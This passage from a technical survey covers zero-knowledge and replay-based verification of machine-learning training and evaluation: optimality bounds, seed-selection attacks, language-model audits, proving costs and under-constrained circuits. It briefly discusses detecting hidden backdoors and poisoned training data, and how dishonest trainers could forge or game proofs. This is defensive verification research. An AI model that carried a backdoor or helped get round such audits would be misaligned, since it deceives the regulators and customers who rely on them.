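Tan and colleagues also apply the bound to the hinge loss, although the derivation assumes a smooth loss and the hinge loss has a corner. The bound still holds there but can be very loose. For $\max(0,1-w)+\tfrac14w^2$, the optimum is at the corner, $w=1$. At $w=0.999$ the gradient is still about $-0.5$, so the bound is 1, while the true distance to the optimum is 0.001. With thousands of examples, each corner matters much less. In their tests on support vector machines, they proved distances between 0.007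 and 0.061.

### Intervals and a pair of sigmoids

Rounding could make the computed gradient smaller than the true one, and the proof would then certify a distance that is too short. Tan's team prevents this with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. The rules for sums and differences are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d],\qquad[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\,b-c].$$

The product of the intervals $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$ runs from the smallest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ to the largest, with the lower bound rounded down and the upper bound rounded up. In the earlier rescaling example, 59,607 divided by 256 becomes the interval from 232 to 233 instead of either number alone. Coarser rounding in these directions widens the interval, which weakens the claim but cannot make it false.

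The sigmoid needs special treatment, because an interval computed from a single approximation, such as the three-piece one, need not contain the true value. Tan's team uses two piecewise linear functions, one that always stays below the sigmoid and one that always stays above it:

$$\sigma_{\text{lo}}(z)\le\sigma(z)\le\sigma_{\text{hi}}(z).$$

For positive scores the sigmoid bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and a line between two of its points lies below. Between 0 and 1, for example, the connecting line runs from 0.5 to 0.731, and the tangent at the midpoint runs from 0.505 to 0.740. The two are never more than 0.009 apart. For negative scores the curve bends the other way and the two kinds of line swap roles. (The paper's step-by-step recipe for the upper function repeats the one for the lower function by mistake, but the principle it states just before is correct.)

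The distances proved for logistic regression were 0.0073 to 0.0084. With 24 fractional bits and 20 pieces, rounding and the sigmoid bounds together contributed 0.0066 to 0.0082 of that. Nearly all of this contribution came from the sigmoid bounds, so using finer pieces to approximate the sigmoid would reduce the distances.

A small penalty magnifies this error, because the last step divides by $\lambda$. An uncertainty of 0.005 in the gradient adds 0.005 to the distance when $\lambda=1$, but 5 when $\lambda=0.001$. The paper's formula for the loss is a sum over all examples, but distances below 0.01 seem possible only if the loss is an average. In a sum, the errors of the sigmoid bounds would add up over tens of thousands of examples.

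### Choosing a convenient seed

A short distance between two models also limits how much their predictions can differ. The sigmoid's slope is at most $\tfrac14$, so for an input $x$

$$|\sigma(w\cdot x)-\sigma(w^*\cdot x)|\le\tfrac14\,\lVert x\rVert\,\epsilon.$$

With 44 normalised features, a typical input has length $\sqrt{44}\approx6.6$. At $\epsilon=0.01$ its predicted probability can then move by at most 0.017.

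Tan and colleagues wanted such a limit because a dishonest trainer can exploit proofs of the training run. A training program derives all its random choices from one number, the *seed*. The trainer can train with many seeds, keep the model that treats a certain case the way they want, and then give a valid proof of that run.

To measure the effect, Tan's team trained a logistic regression with one seed as a reference and another 1,000 with different seeds. They counted the test examples whose predicted class changed under at least one of the seeds. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random models within a distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum. For confident predictions, with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55, the shares were:

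| Dataset | 1,000 seeds | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=0.05$ | $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.67% | 0.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Bank | 3.32% | 0.76% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Chess, smaller sample | 13.54% | 2.48% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Chess, larger sample | 13.40% | 3.10% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Heart | 1.50% | 0.43% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The 13.5% is the share of cases whose predictions a trainer could have changed by picking the right seed for each case, not the share that a single seed would change. It is the relevant figure for a person whose application someone wants to reject.

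The results were worse for borderline predictions, those between 0.45 and 0.55. Changing the seed changed 43 to 49% of them, and random models within $\epsilon=0.01$ of the optimum still changed 10 to 16%. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the random models changed at least 89%, so a loose distance gives the trainer more freedom over these cases than the choice of seed does. A deliberate trainer could also do more than the random models did, by moving the weights in exactly the direction that affects one input. The formula above covers that case, and at $\epsilon=0.01$ it limits the change to less than 0.05 for most, but not all, of the test examples.

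The 13.5% in the seed experiment probably applies to training that has not converged. A convex loss with a penalty has only one minimum, so seeds can matter this much only if training ends well away from it. But in another experiment in the same paper, 1,000 logistic regressions on the Adult data all ended within $10^{-5}$ of the optimum, so choosing among them could not have changed a confident prediction. The two experiments must have used different training settings.

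### What the check costs and where it works

Tan's team compared the check with a proof of 1,000 training epochs (passes over the data). The check replaces 1,000 gradient computations with one, but that one takes more computation because it uses intervals. For logistic regression, the check was up to 246 times smaller as a Boolean circuit, which works on single bits, but only 3.7 to 4.6 times smaller as an arithmetic circuit.

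The arithmetic figure probably understates the saving. The count given for the full training run is almost exactly two multiplications per training record, feature and epoch, so it can't include rounding. The count for the check is over 200 multiplications per record and feature, so it evidently does include rounding. Postponing the rounding would reduce the check's count considerably, because the weights and data are exact fixed-point numbers and, in a large field, the score needs no interval until it reaches the sigmoid.

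The implementation is interactive and uses Boolean circuits. Running it between two machines took 13 minutes to 4.9 hours per dataset and exchanged 4 to 203 GB. Tan and colleagues estimate that the protocol by Garg's team would need about 145 hours for 1,000 epochs on data similar to the slowest dataset, though its proofs are much smaller. The same condition could be encoded as an R1CS and proved with a SNARK. At the speed Setty measured for Spartan, this would take more than four hours for the smallest dataset with the arithmetic circuit unmodified.

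The method also needs a convex loss, and the usual losses of deep networks are not convex. For example, the gradient of $(w^2-1)^2$ is zero at its two minima, $w=1$ and $w=-1$, but also at the local maximum between them, $w=0$. A small gradient therefore does not indicate how far the weights are from a minimum. Researchers have rewritten some networks, such as two-layer ReLU networks, as convex problems, but the method still does not work for the networks whose training steps Kaizen proves in 15 minutes each.

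For these networks, members of the same group later proposed a different property. *Sharpness* measures how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly:

$$S_\rho(w)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\bigl(L(w+\delta)-L(w)\bigr).$$

Changing $w$ by $\rho=0.1$ raises the loss by 0.01 at the minimum of $w^2$ and by 1 at the minimum of $100w^2$, so the second minimum is sharper. Models in flat regions tend to do better on new data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* refines the measure by applying a short series of such changes to the weights, each computed on a small random batch, and recording the sharpness after each. These changes soon move a model in a narrow flat spot onto a slope that a single test could miss. In the paper's experiments, this method exposed overfitted models and models with hidden backdoors that had looked fine on test data.

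Proving the score for the image classifier VGG-11 took 89 minutes. The paper estimates that a step-by-step proof of 150 epochs would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. But the two proofs support very different claims, because a good score does not show that the model is near any optimum or that a particular algorithm produced it. The link between flatness and performance on new data is also mainly empirical.

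### Testing a language model on text chosen afterwards

The most direct property to prove is the model's score on a test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combined proofs of single answers into a proof of a benchmark result. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a customer can later ask for evidence that the same model is still in use. For a language model with only 250,000 weights, proving one generated token took 46 minutes. South and colleagues note that such a proof is only as useful as the test. If the test is public, the developer can train on it and prove a high but meaningless score.

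zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, has the auditor choose the test after the trainer has committed to the model:

1. The auditor fixes the loss function and a range of acceptable values. The trainer compiles the model's architecture and the loss into a circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and commits to the resulting loss and to the intermediate values.
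5. The trainer proves the computation from the last layer back to the first, with sumcheck for matrix products and lookup arguments for functions such as softmax.
6. The auditor checks that the layers fit together and that the opened values match the commitments, and accepts if the loss is in the agreed range.

The trainer can no longer adapt the model to the texts, but this helps only if the texts are hard to predict. An auditor who always draws from the same public collection gives the trainer a strong incentive to train on all of it.

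The auditor can ask for the usual next-token prediction loss, or for the difference in loss between two groups of texts as a fairness check. The loss on one particular text gives some evidence of whether the model has memorised it, so the result can reveal something about the training data even though the proof reveals nothing beyond the result.

For one text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report the following figures on an A100 GPU:

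| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1 billion weights | 138 s | 53 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 59 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. That is only 8.3 times as long as for a model with 125 million weights, though the larger model has 104 times as many. Softmax accounts for more than half of the proving time in the models above, and the time it takes does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. Commitment time does grow in proportion, and at the reported rate, committing to 13 billion weights would take about half an hour, but the trainer can reuse the commitment for every later audit.

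These figures are best read as estimates, because none comes from timing a complete proof of a real model. Liang's team timed the main operations separately on synthetic data of the right dimensions and added up the results, so the totals leave out any operation they did not measure. For the comparison across model sizes, they also interpolated some of the times for nonlinear functions.

A text of 512 tokens is also a small sample. The paper cites earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 2, their average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect an improvement of 0.33 but not a much smaller one. A single text may also be unusual in other ways, so a serious audit would need many texts, and each would add proving time.

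### Procedure or result

Garg and colleagues argue against proving only the result of training, and the gradient bound addresses part of their argument. It limits how far short of the optimum training can have stopped, and it works for logistic regression, which has no formula for the exact solution. But they also point out that rules on fairness or privacy may require a particular training procedure, and no measurement of the final weights can show that the trainer followed it.

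Privacy rules can conflict with a proof of optimality because the noise in differentially private training moves the model away from the optimum. A regulator who insisted on a very small optimality tolerance $\epsilon$ would leave less room for that noise. For convex losses, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a training algorithm that allows both. The prover shows that the gradient is small at a few intermediate solutions and that the right noise was then added to each, without replaying the search for them.

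Tan and colleagues object that a correctly executed run can still produce a biased model if the trainer chose the seed. The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. A verifier can supply the seed, but then has to be involved before training starts, and a trainer with many verifiers cannot repeat the training for each of them. A public source of random numbers adds an outside party that everyone has to trust. The seed can also be derived from the commitment to the data, but a commitment that hides the data contains a random number, which the trainer can change to get a new seed and try again. Deriving the seed from a hash of the data alone prevents this, but the proof then has to cover the hash as well.

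How serious the attack is depends on how much compute a training run takes. Trying 1,000 seeds is easy for a logistic regression but infeasible for a large language model. The attack is therefore easiest on the kind of model where the gradient bound is available as a defence. Moderately sized deep networks are harder to defend, because a trainer can run a few dozen seeds and no comparable bound exists.

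A developer can also prove both the procedure and the result. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit as doing this with a training proof followed by audits. This would answer Garg's objection but only partly answer Tan's, because a later test exposes a biased seed only if it includes the cases the trainer wanted to influence.

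## The cost of proving compared with the cost of training

Proving training takes far longer than the training itself, often thousands of times as long. The ratio varies because some of the proving work happens once per run, some at every step, and some for every example.

### Where the overhead comes from

Processors multiply two 64-bit floating-point numbers in a single instruction, but they have no instructions for arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a product in a 128-bit field takes several multiplications and a reduction. The floating-point instruction also rounds the result, whereas a proof needs range checks for rounding. In R1CS, the 48 constraints for rounding a product far outnumber the one for multiplying. Commitments add hashing or elliptic-curve operations, which take much longer than multiplications. Proving the whole run with a single SNARK usually requires keeping every intermediate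 value in memory. Folding and recursion avoid this, but each step's circuit then has to include part of a verifier.

| Source of overhead | What it grows with |
|---|---|
| Field arithmetic | Number of weights × examples processed |
| Range checks | Each neuron's output and gradient for every example, and each weight at every step |
| Committing to the dataset | Size of the dataset, once per run |
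| Committing to the weights | Number of weights × number of steps |
| Memory | The whole run for a single SNARK, one step with folding or recursion |
| Recursion | Number of steps, and also the number of weights if the circuit hashes them |

Doubling the batch size and halving the number of training steps leaves the amount of field arithmetic unchanged but halves the work of recursion and of committing to the weights.

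### Simulated parties and short proofs

The clearest measured breakdown comes from the logistic regression proof by Garg and colleagues. Training mixes two kinds of operation, so their system combines the methods behind SNARKs, which handle additions and multiplications well, with secure multi-party computation (MPC), where rounding and comparisons are easier.

In *MPC-in-the-head*, the prover simulates such a computation alone:

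1. The prover splits the data into shares for 512 imaginary parties and works out everything each of them would compute and send.
2. The prover commits to each party's record of the computation.
3. The verifier picks 64 parties at random and checks that their records follow the rules and agree with one another.

Any 64 parties together hold too few shares to learn anything about the data. A dishonest prover would have to falsify at least half of the records to change the result, so the probability that all 64 picks miss the falsified records is at most $2^{-64}$.

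The shares are points on polynomials. Take the secrets 3 and 5, and hide them as the values at $X=0$ of two random lines, $3+2X$ and $5+X$. Three parties receive the values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9 for one secret and 6, 7 and 8 for the other. Each party multiplies its own two shares, which gives 30, 49 and 72. These three numbers lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is

$$3\cdot30-3\cdot49+72=15,$$

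the product of the secrets. The parties can also add up many such products without communicating. They exchange messages only to turn the parabola back into a line, once per sum. In the real system each polynomial carries 64 secrets instead of one.

The proof grows much more slowly than the number of features. For a batch of 1,024 records, increasing the number of features from 128 to 1,024 raises the size of the main part of the proof from 623 to 765 kB.

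To round a number, the parties reveal it with a random mask added. They use the same method for the comparisons in the three-piece sigmoid, because the top bit of a suitably shifted number shows whether it exceeds a threshold. Random rounding could give the wrong answer here, so the prover chooses a mask that turns all the lower bits of the sum into ones. If the lower bits are 0110, the mask ends in 1001 and the sum in 1111. No carry can reach the top bit, and the verifier learns nothing about the number from the lower bits of the sum.

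In ordinary MPC, a trusted party can supply the masks. Here the prover supplies them and must prove that they are in the right range. Range checks are therefore still needed, but they apply to random masks, so the prover can do them before the data exist.

SNARK techniques keep the proof small. Each of the 64 opened parties holds a share of the whole dataset, and together these shares are as large as the dataset. The prover commits to the shares as polynomials instead of sending them, and uses a form of sumcheck to show that each party added and multiplied correctly. The commitments use only hash functions, which are much faster than elliptic-curve operations.

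### The measurements

Garg and colleagues timed one pass over 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Their two points of comparison are ordinary training, at 1 second, and training in a 128-bit field, at 11.5 seconds without rounding or the sigmoid. The proof has three phases:

| Phase | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: masks and their range checks | not measured | not measured | under 140 MB |
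| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online: the training itself | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

The online phase takes 518 times as long as ordinary training, or 45 times as long as training in finite-field arithmetic. With the data checks, proving takes 4,208 seconds, and the ratios rise to about 4,200 and 366. These ratios are too low because they leave out the offline phase, which the team did not implement.

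Most of the measured time is spent checking that two arrangements of the data contain the same numbers, which is not part of the learning itself. The prover shares the data in both arrangements because the prediction reads each batch row by row and the gradient reads it column by column. When the number of records quadruples from 65,536 to 262,144, the time for these checks grows by a factor of about 4.4.

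If later passes use the same batches, the prover has to do the data checks only once. Ten passes would then take about 8,900 seconds to prove, or 890 times as long as ordinary training, and with more passes the ratio falls toward 518. Proving 1,000 passes would take 145 hours, the figure Tan and colleagues used in their comparison. But the online proof grows with every batch, so using batches of 256 records instead of 1,024 would increase its size from 196 to about 320 MB per pass.

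Verification takes less than 30 seconds, but retraining the model takes only one second. A verifier who was allowed to see the data would save time by repeating the training. For a model this small, the proof is useful because it keeps the data and weights private.

Garg and colleagues ruled out Groth16 because of its memory use. One pass in R1CS would take roughly 580 million constraints. At 32 bytes per field element, the witness and the vectors $Az$, $Bz$ and $Cz$ would fill about 75 GB, and the group elements from the setup would need even more. At the speed Setty measured, the proof would take about 12 hours. A very large server might manage one pass, but ten passes in a single proof would need ten times the memory. An earlier attempt with another SNARK, Ligero++, used a simpler linear model and only 2,000 records, and still ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine.

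The MPC-based design can read its data from disk piece by piece, but the prototype does not yet do so and ran on a machine with 512 GB of memory. The team expects a better version to run on a laptop. The prototype also used a single processor thread, so its running times give little indication of how fast the design could run on a GPU.

### From one step to a whole run

For deep networks, most published figures cover single steps, and estimates for a whole run have to multiply them. At Kaizen's 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, 10,000 steps take

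$$10{,}000\cdot882\ \text{s}=8.82\cdot10^6\ \text{s}\approx102\ \text{days},$$

assuming that one machine proves the steps one after another and that each takes equally long. With batches of 16, 10,000 steps cover only 160,000 images, or about three passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. A hundred passes would take almost nine years. Among measured results, Liang and colleagues cite 100 hours for DPproof, an interactive system that proved differentially private training on features extracted from CIFAR-10.

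For language models, it is easier to count multiplications. In training, each weight takes part in about three products per token: one in the forward pass, one for the weight's own gradient and one for the gradient passed to the layer below. A small model with 124 million weights, trained on a billion tokens, therefore needs

$$3\cdot1.24\cdot10^8\cdot10^9\approx3.7\cdot10^{17}$$

products, not counting those inside the attention mechanism. How long this takes to prove depends almost entirely on the method.

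Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove about a million constraints per second, and that checking one floating-point multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. Sun and colleagues' zkDL avoids writing out the products and proves about 2 billion products per second, judging by its time of 0.86 seconds per step. The fastest recent figure is for inference. FlashProve, the prototype in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proves that a committed model produced a given answer. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve's proofs therefore cover nearly 2 trillion products per second.

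| Method | Products per second | Time for $3.7\cdot10^{17}$ products on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point, 90 constraints per product | 11,000 | 1 million years |
| Fixed point, one constraint per product | 1 million | 12,000 years |
| zkDL's speed for training | 2.2 billion | 5 years |
| FlashProve's speed for inference | 1.9 trillion | 2.3 days |

The last row is optimistic, because nobody has shown that training proofs can run at this speed. Unlike inference, training also needs new commitments to the weights at every step. These need not take long if the batches are large. With half a million tokens per batch, the run has 2,000 steps. Liang and colleagues report that they can commit to about 8 million weights per second. At that rate, committing to the weights would take about 9 hours over the whole run, or 26 hours if Adam's two running averages are included. With batches of 10,000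 tokens, committing to all three would take 54 days. Gradients also need more precision than inference does, which makes rounding and range checks slower.

zkDL's figure is probably too pessimistic, because its batches of 64 examples spread the work on each weight over very few products. A system designed for this kind of run would likely fall somewhere between the last two rows.

### Faster hardware and better protocols

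Using more GPUs shortens proving time but does not reduce the total computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof that takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs would take 25 minutes on 16,384, and that both would cost about \$14,000. Proofs of training are well suited to being split across many GPUs because the prover can work on many steps at the same time once training is over. Only merging the proofs has to wait, and merging them in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, keeps this stage short.

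Better protocols reduce proving time. Replacing written-out products with sumcheck accounts for most of the difference between the 12,000 years and the 5 years in the table. Garg and colleagues expect a 64-bit field to make proofs faster and smaller, but their rounding method currently needs 128 bits. For floating-point proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to reduce the 90 constraints per product to between 30 and 50.

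Even the best current systems add overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model. This is affordable for small models. An H100 that sustains $4\cdot10^{14}$ operations per second could train the 124-million-weight model in about half an hour. At \$2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about \$1 and a proof at FlashProve's speed about \$110. For a \$100 million training run, a proof with the same overhead would cost \$7 billion to \$9.5 billion.

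### Repeating the training run

Proposals for verifying larger training runs require less computation but give up some of the properties of a proof of training. In the most direct approach, an auditor repeats the run and compares the results. This is difficult because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and so produce slightly different weights.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes these differences by rounding. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually makes their results match. This fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU computes 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the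 same way.

If the final weights still differ, the two sides look for the first step where they disagree. Each keeps a Merkle tree of the hashed weights, and a binary search through 78,000 steps takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed step.

The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU, both for training the image classifier ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning the 117-million-weight GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues report that it slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by 1.3 to 1.7. These factors probably don't include the slower 64-bit arithmetic, because a step of VGG-11 with 16 images still took 6 seconds. At 96 MB per step, the logs for a hundred passes over CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 would take up about 7.5 TB, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions in each step.

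The auditor has to see the data and the weights and needs enough hardware to repeat the run, so this approach provides no privacy and verification takes a lot of computation. The client also has to find at least one honest auditor. A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions near the boundaries, but in the paper's tests, differences between GPUs changed the model much less than changing the order of the training data did.

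### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program on the trainer's machine repeats only about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and compares the results. For every update, it also records hashes of the data batch and the optimiser's state, along with a *sketch* of the weights. It signs these records and links them in a chain so that nobody can change an earlier entry unnoticed.

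The sketch consists of a few fixed weighted sums of each row of a weight matrix, and the program hashes these sums. If a row has three weights and the sketch is their sum, changing one weight changes the sketch, so a cheater has to change at least two to keep it the same. With $l$ well-chosen sums, any change that leaves all of them intact must affect more than $l$ weights in the row. Altering only a few weights in a row therefore changes the sketch, and widespread alterations are easier to detect when the program repeats an update.

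Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This overhead is far smaller than a factor of 70, but the guarantee is much weaker. If the program checks 1% of the updates, it will miss a single false update 99% of the time, though the probability that it misses all of 500 false updates is 0.7%. In experiments, the system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace training data on the scale that earlier research had found necessary to corrupt a model.

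The fast version also depends on the trainer not being able to tamper with the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own hardware and is protected only by obfuscation. This protection is far weaker than that of a SNARK, which rests on mathematical assumptions. Liu and Sharma describe a version that proves the program's execution cryptographically, but the reported speeds are for the obfuscated one. The verifier also needs the final weights, which a proof of training would keep secret.

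### A design for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the weights and architecture private and using zero-knowledge proofs only for randomly chosen parts of the run. They estimate costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, on a training budget of \$100 million.

Proving every matrix product for just 2,048 tokens would take about $2\cdot10^{17}$ constraints, or roughly seven years on 1,024 GPUs. (The paper gives a total 25 times as high, which does not fit the matrix sizes it lists.) The proof therefore checks 4,605 random entries of each product, which reduces the constraints to $2.6\cdot10^{13}$ and the time to 7 hours. If at least 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses every wrong entry is about $10^{-20}$. But a single false entry in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384 has a 0.014% chance of being in the sample.

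This proof covers only a small part of a real training step, although the paper calls it a full-step proof. The run processes about 15 trillion tokens over what the paper assumes are 100,000 steps. That is about 150 million tokens per step, more than 70,000 times the 2,048 that the proof covers. The suggested audit plan of ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones would cost \$326,000.

The trainer's own costs are higher. Forcing the GPUs to add in a fixed order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Hashing the intermediate results would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%. The projected total overhead is 2 to 10% of the budget. Other researchers had earlier estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training.

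The team measured only one of these costs, the slowdown from fixed-order arithmetic. It has not built a prover, and it assumed both the proving speed and the 90 constraints per product. Nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating point, which the paper calls the greatest risk to the plan. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts architectures, which activate only some of a model's weights for each token. Many of the largest current models use both.

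### Use in practice

The tools that developers can try today do not provide a full proof of training for large models. Anthropic's open-source FlashProve is a prototype and covers only inference. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could one day help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where developers can submit training runs with their certificates. In a survey updated in August 2026, Allen and colleagues concluded that AI and "crypto" (in their usage, both cryptography and cryptocurrencies) were still in the very early stages of meaningful integration.

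## What an accepted proof does and does not guarantee

Suppose a verifier accepts a proof for a dataset commitment $\sigma$, a model commitment $\sigma'$ and a public training specification. Except with negligible probability, the prover then knows values that satisfy the constraints and match both commitments. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, in *VeriDP* (2026), state this formally for differentially private training. For every efficient prover there is an extractor such that

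$$\Pr[\text{extractor finds } w \text{ with } (x,w)\in R]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}]-\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $x$ stands for the public values, $w$ for the witness and $R$ for the set of pairs that satisfy the constraints. The last term is negligible in the security parameter $\lambda$.

The formula does not refer to GPUs, customers or model quality. To conclude that the credit company trained its model properly, a regulator must also assume or verify that the constraints express the right procedure, the cryptography is secure, the data are what they should be, and customers are dealing with the committed model.

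### Constraints that allow too much

A circuit is *under-constrained* if it accepts values that the intended computation would never produce. One example is the circuit whose missing range check allowed 1.3 times 0.7 to come out as 32,769. Testing with honest witnesses does not reveal such a fault, because they satisfy the constraints with or without the check. The verifier cannot detect it either, because a proof made from a forged witness also passes.

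Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, found and repaired such a fault in a verifier for linear regression. The prover commits to the errors $e_i=s_i-y_i$ and proves that the gradient is $\sum_i e_i x_i$, but nothing tied the committed errors to the predictions and labels. In the earlier worked step, the true error of $-1$ leads to the weights $(0.625,0)$. A prover who committed to an error of 1 instead would have reached $(0.375,-0.5)$ with an acceptable proof. The repair checks at a random point $r$ that

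$$\tilde e(r)=\sum_j w_j\,\tilde X_j(r)-\tilde y(r),$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the multilinear extension of feature column $j$.

Batch selection seems to leave a similar gap. A private selector $b_i$ marks the examples in each batch, and the gradient is $\sum_i b_i e_i x_i$. The thesis's verification algorithm lists no check that $b_i$ is 0 or 1, so a trainer could give an example a weight of 1,000, or of $-1$ to push the model away from it. Requiring $b_i(1-b_i)=0$ would prevent this, but a trainer could still choose the batches unless a public rule fixed them.

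Machine-learning circuits can also contain too many checks, because compilers assemble them from building blocks that each bring their own. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, published in September 2026, shows why removing them is risky. Take the constraints

$$x+y=10,\qquad 0\le x\le10,\qquad 0\le y\le10.$$

Either range check is redundant, because the other one and the equation imply it. With both gone, the circuit accepts $x=-5$ and $y=15$.

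The paper's tool works out what the constraints imply about each variable, such as its range or some of its bits, and records which constraints each conclusion depends on. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it without circular reasoning. On 13 inference circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints on a smaller set of circuits. On a circuit of 116 constraints, a general-purpose solver took 11.4 hours to reach the same answer that the tool reached in 0.06 seconds.

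A circuit can have many checks and still be unsound. Researchers who wanted to test R1CS circuits using circomlib-ml, a commonly cited Circom library for machine learning, found that it was under-constrained and had to add the missing checks themselves.

### Formal verification

The same paper includes a soundness proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, showing that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original. That is the right guarantee for an optimiser, but it means the smaller circuit keeps every fault of the original, such as a range check that the compiler omitted.

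Other tools look for missing checks. *Sound Debloating* describes QED², which tests whether a circuit's inputs uniquely determine its outputs and has found real vulnerabilities in deployed Circom code. But a unique output can still be wrong. Modulo 101, the constraint $r\cdot11=30$ has exactly one solution, 67, so it would pass this test even though the C program it is meant to encode returns 2.

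Full verification would require a theorem that any values satisfying the constraints decode to the weights that the training specification prescribes. Because training circuits repeat the same step, this doesn't require analysing billions of constraints separately. If the theorem holds for one step, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, it holds for the whole run by induction. Someone still has to write the specification, and no later check would detect a wrong formula in it.

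### Cryptographic assumptions

Soundness also depends on certain computations being infeasible. Groth16 further requires that nobody kept the secrets from its setup. In practice, many people each contribute a secret, and a forger would need all of them. Sharma's system needs the same kind of setup, but the prototype derives its secrets from fixed strings in its code. This is harmless for measuring speed, but anyone could derive the same secrets and forge proofs.

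A setup can fail even if every participant is honest. The published output of an early setup for the cryptocurrency Zcash included some values that should have been withheld, and these let a cheating prover turn a proof of one statement into a proof of another. *Sound Debloating* cites this case as an under-constrained circuit, but the error was in the setup, not the constraints.

Groth16 and Pedersen commitments also rely on the *discrete logarithm* problem. Given group elements $G$ and $H=hG$, nobody should be able to find $h$. Suppose a prover commits to $w=3$ with the random number $k=4$, which gives $3G+4H$. If $h=5$, this equals $23G$, but so does $8G+3H$. A prover who knows $h$ can therefore claim later that the committed value was 8. With real group sizes, the same method would let a prover replace the training data after committing to them. A large quantum computer could compute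 discrete logarithms, but it could not break commitments based only on hash functions, such as those Garg and colleagues use, in this way.

The third assumption concerns the *Fiat–Shamir* method, in which a hash function replaces the verifier's random challenges. The hash has to cover everything the prover should already have fixed, or the prover can adapt the omitted part to the challenge. The prover can also make as many attempts as it likes in private. An error probability of $2^{-50}$ is tiny if each attempt needs a live verifier, but a prover who could test a billion variants a second would expect to succeed within about 13 days. VeriDP's software offers a 61-bit field for speed and one of about 255 bits, because Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that the smaller field may not be secure enough for every use. Even with the larger field, security rests on the assumption that the hash behaves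 like a random function. Cryptographers have built protocols that are secure with random challenges but insecure with any actual hash function.

Nobody has proved that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so a mathematical advance could break Groth16 and Pedersen commitments even without a quantum computer. New proofs would then be worthless, but old ones would still keep their private data hidden, because Pedersen commitments and Groth16 proofs with an honest setup hide it even from someone with unlimited computing power. A proof reliably dated to before the break would still be some evidence for its claim.

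### What the commitment fixes about the data

A commitment prevents the trainer from changing the data later, but the data may have been unlawful, unrepresentative or poisoned from the start. Signatures help only partly. A signature on a loan record shows who supplied the record, but not whether the customer agreed to its use. Allen and colleagues give a similar example of a program that fetches a weather report from a particular website. A trusted system can show that the report came from that site, but not that the report is accurate.

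Constraints can include anything a program can calculate from the data, such as the share of records from each region or a comparison with a list of forbidden works, as in ZkAudit. They cannot verify consent, because a program cannot calculate it from the numbers in a record. Poisoning is hard to detect because an attacker can choose altered records that look ordinary one by one, and a proof of training on poisoned data is still valid.

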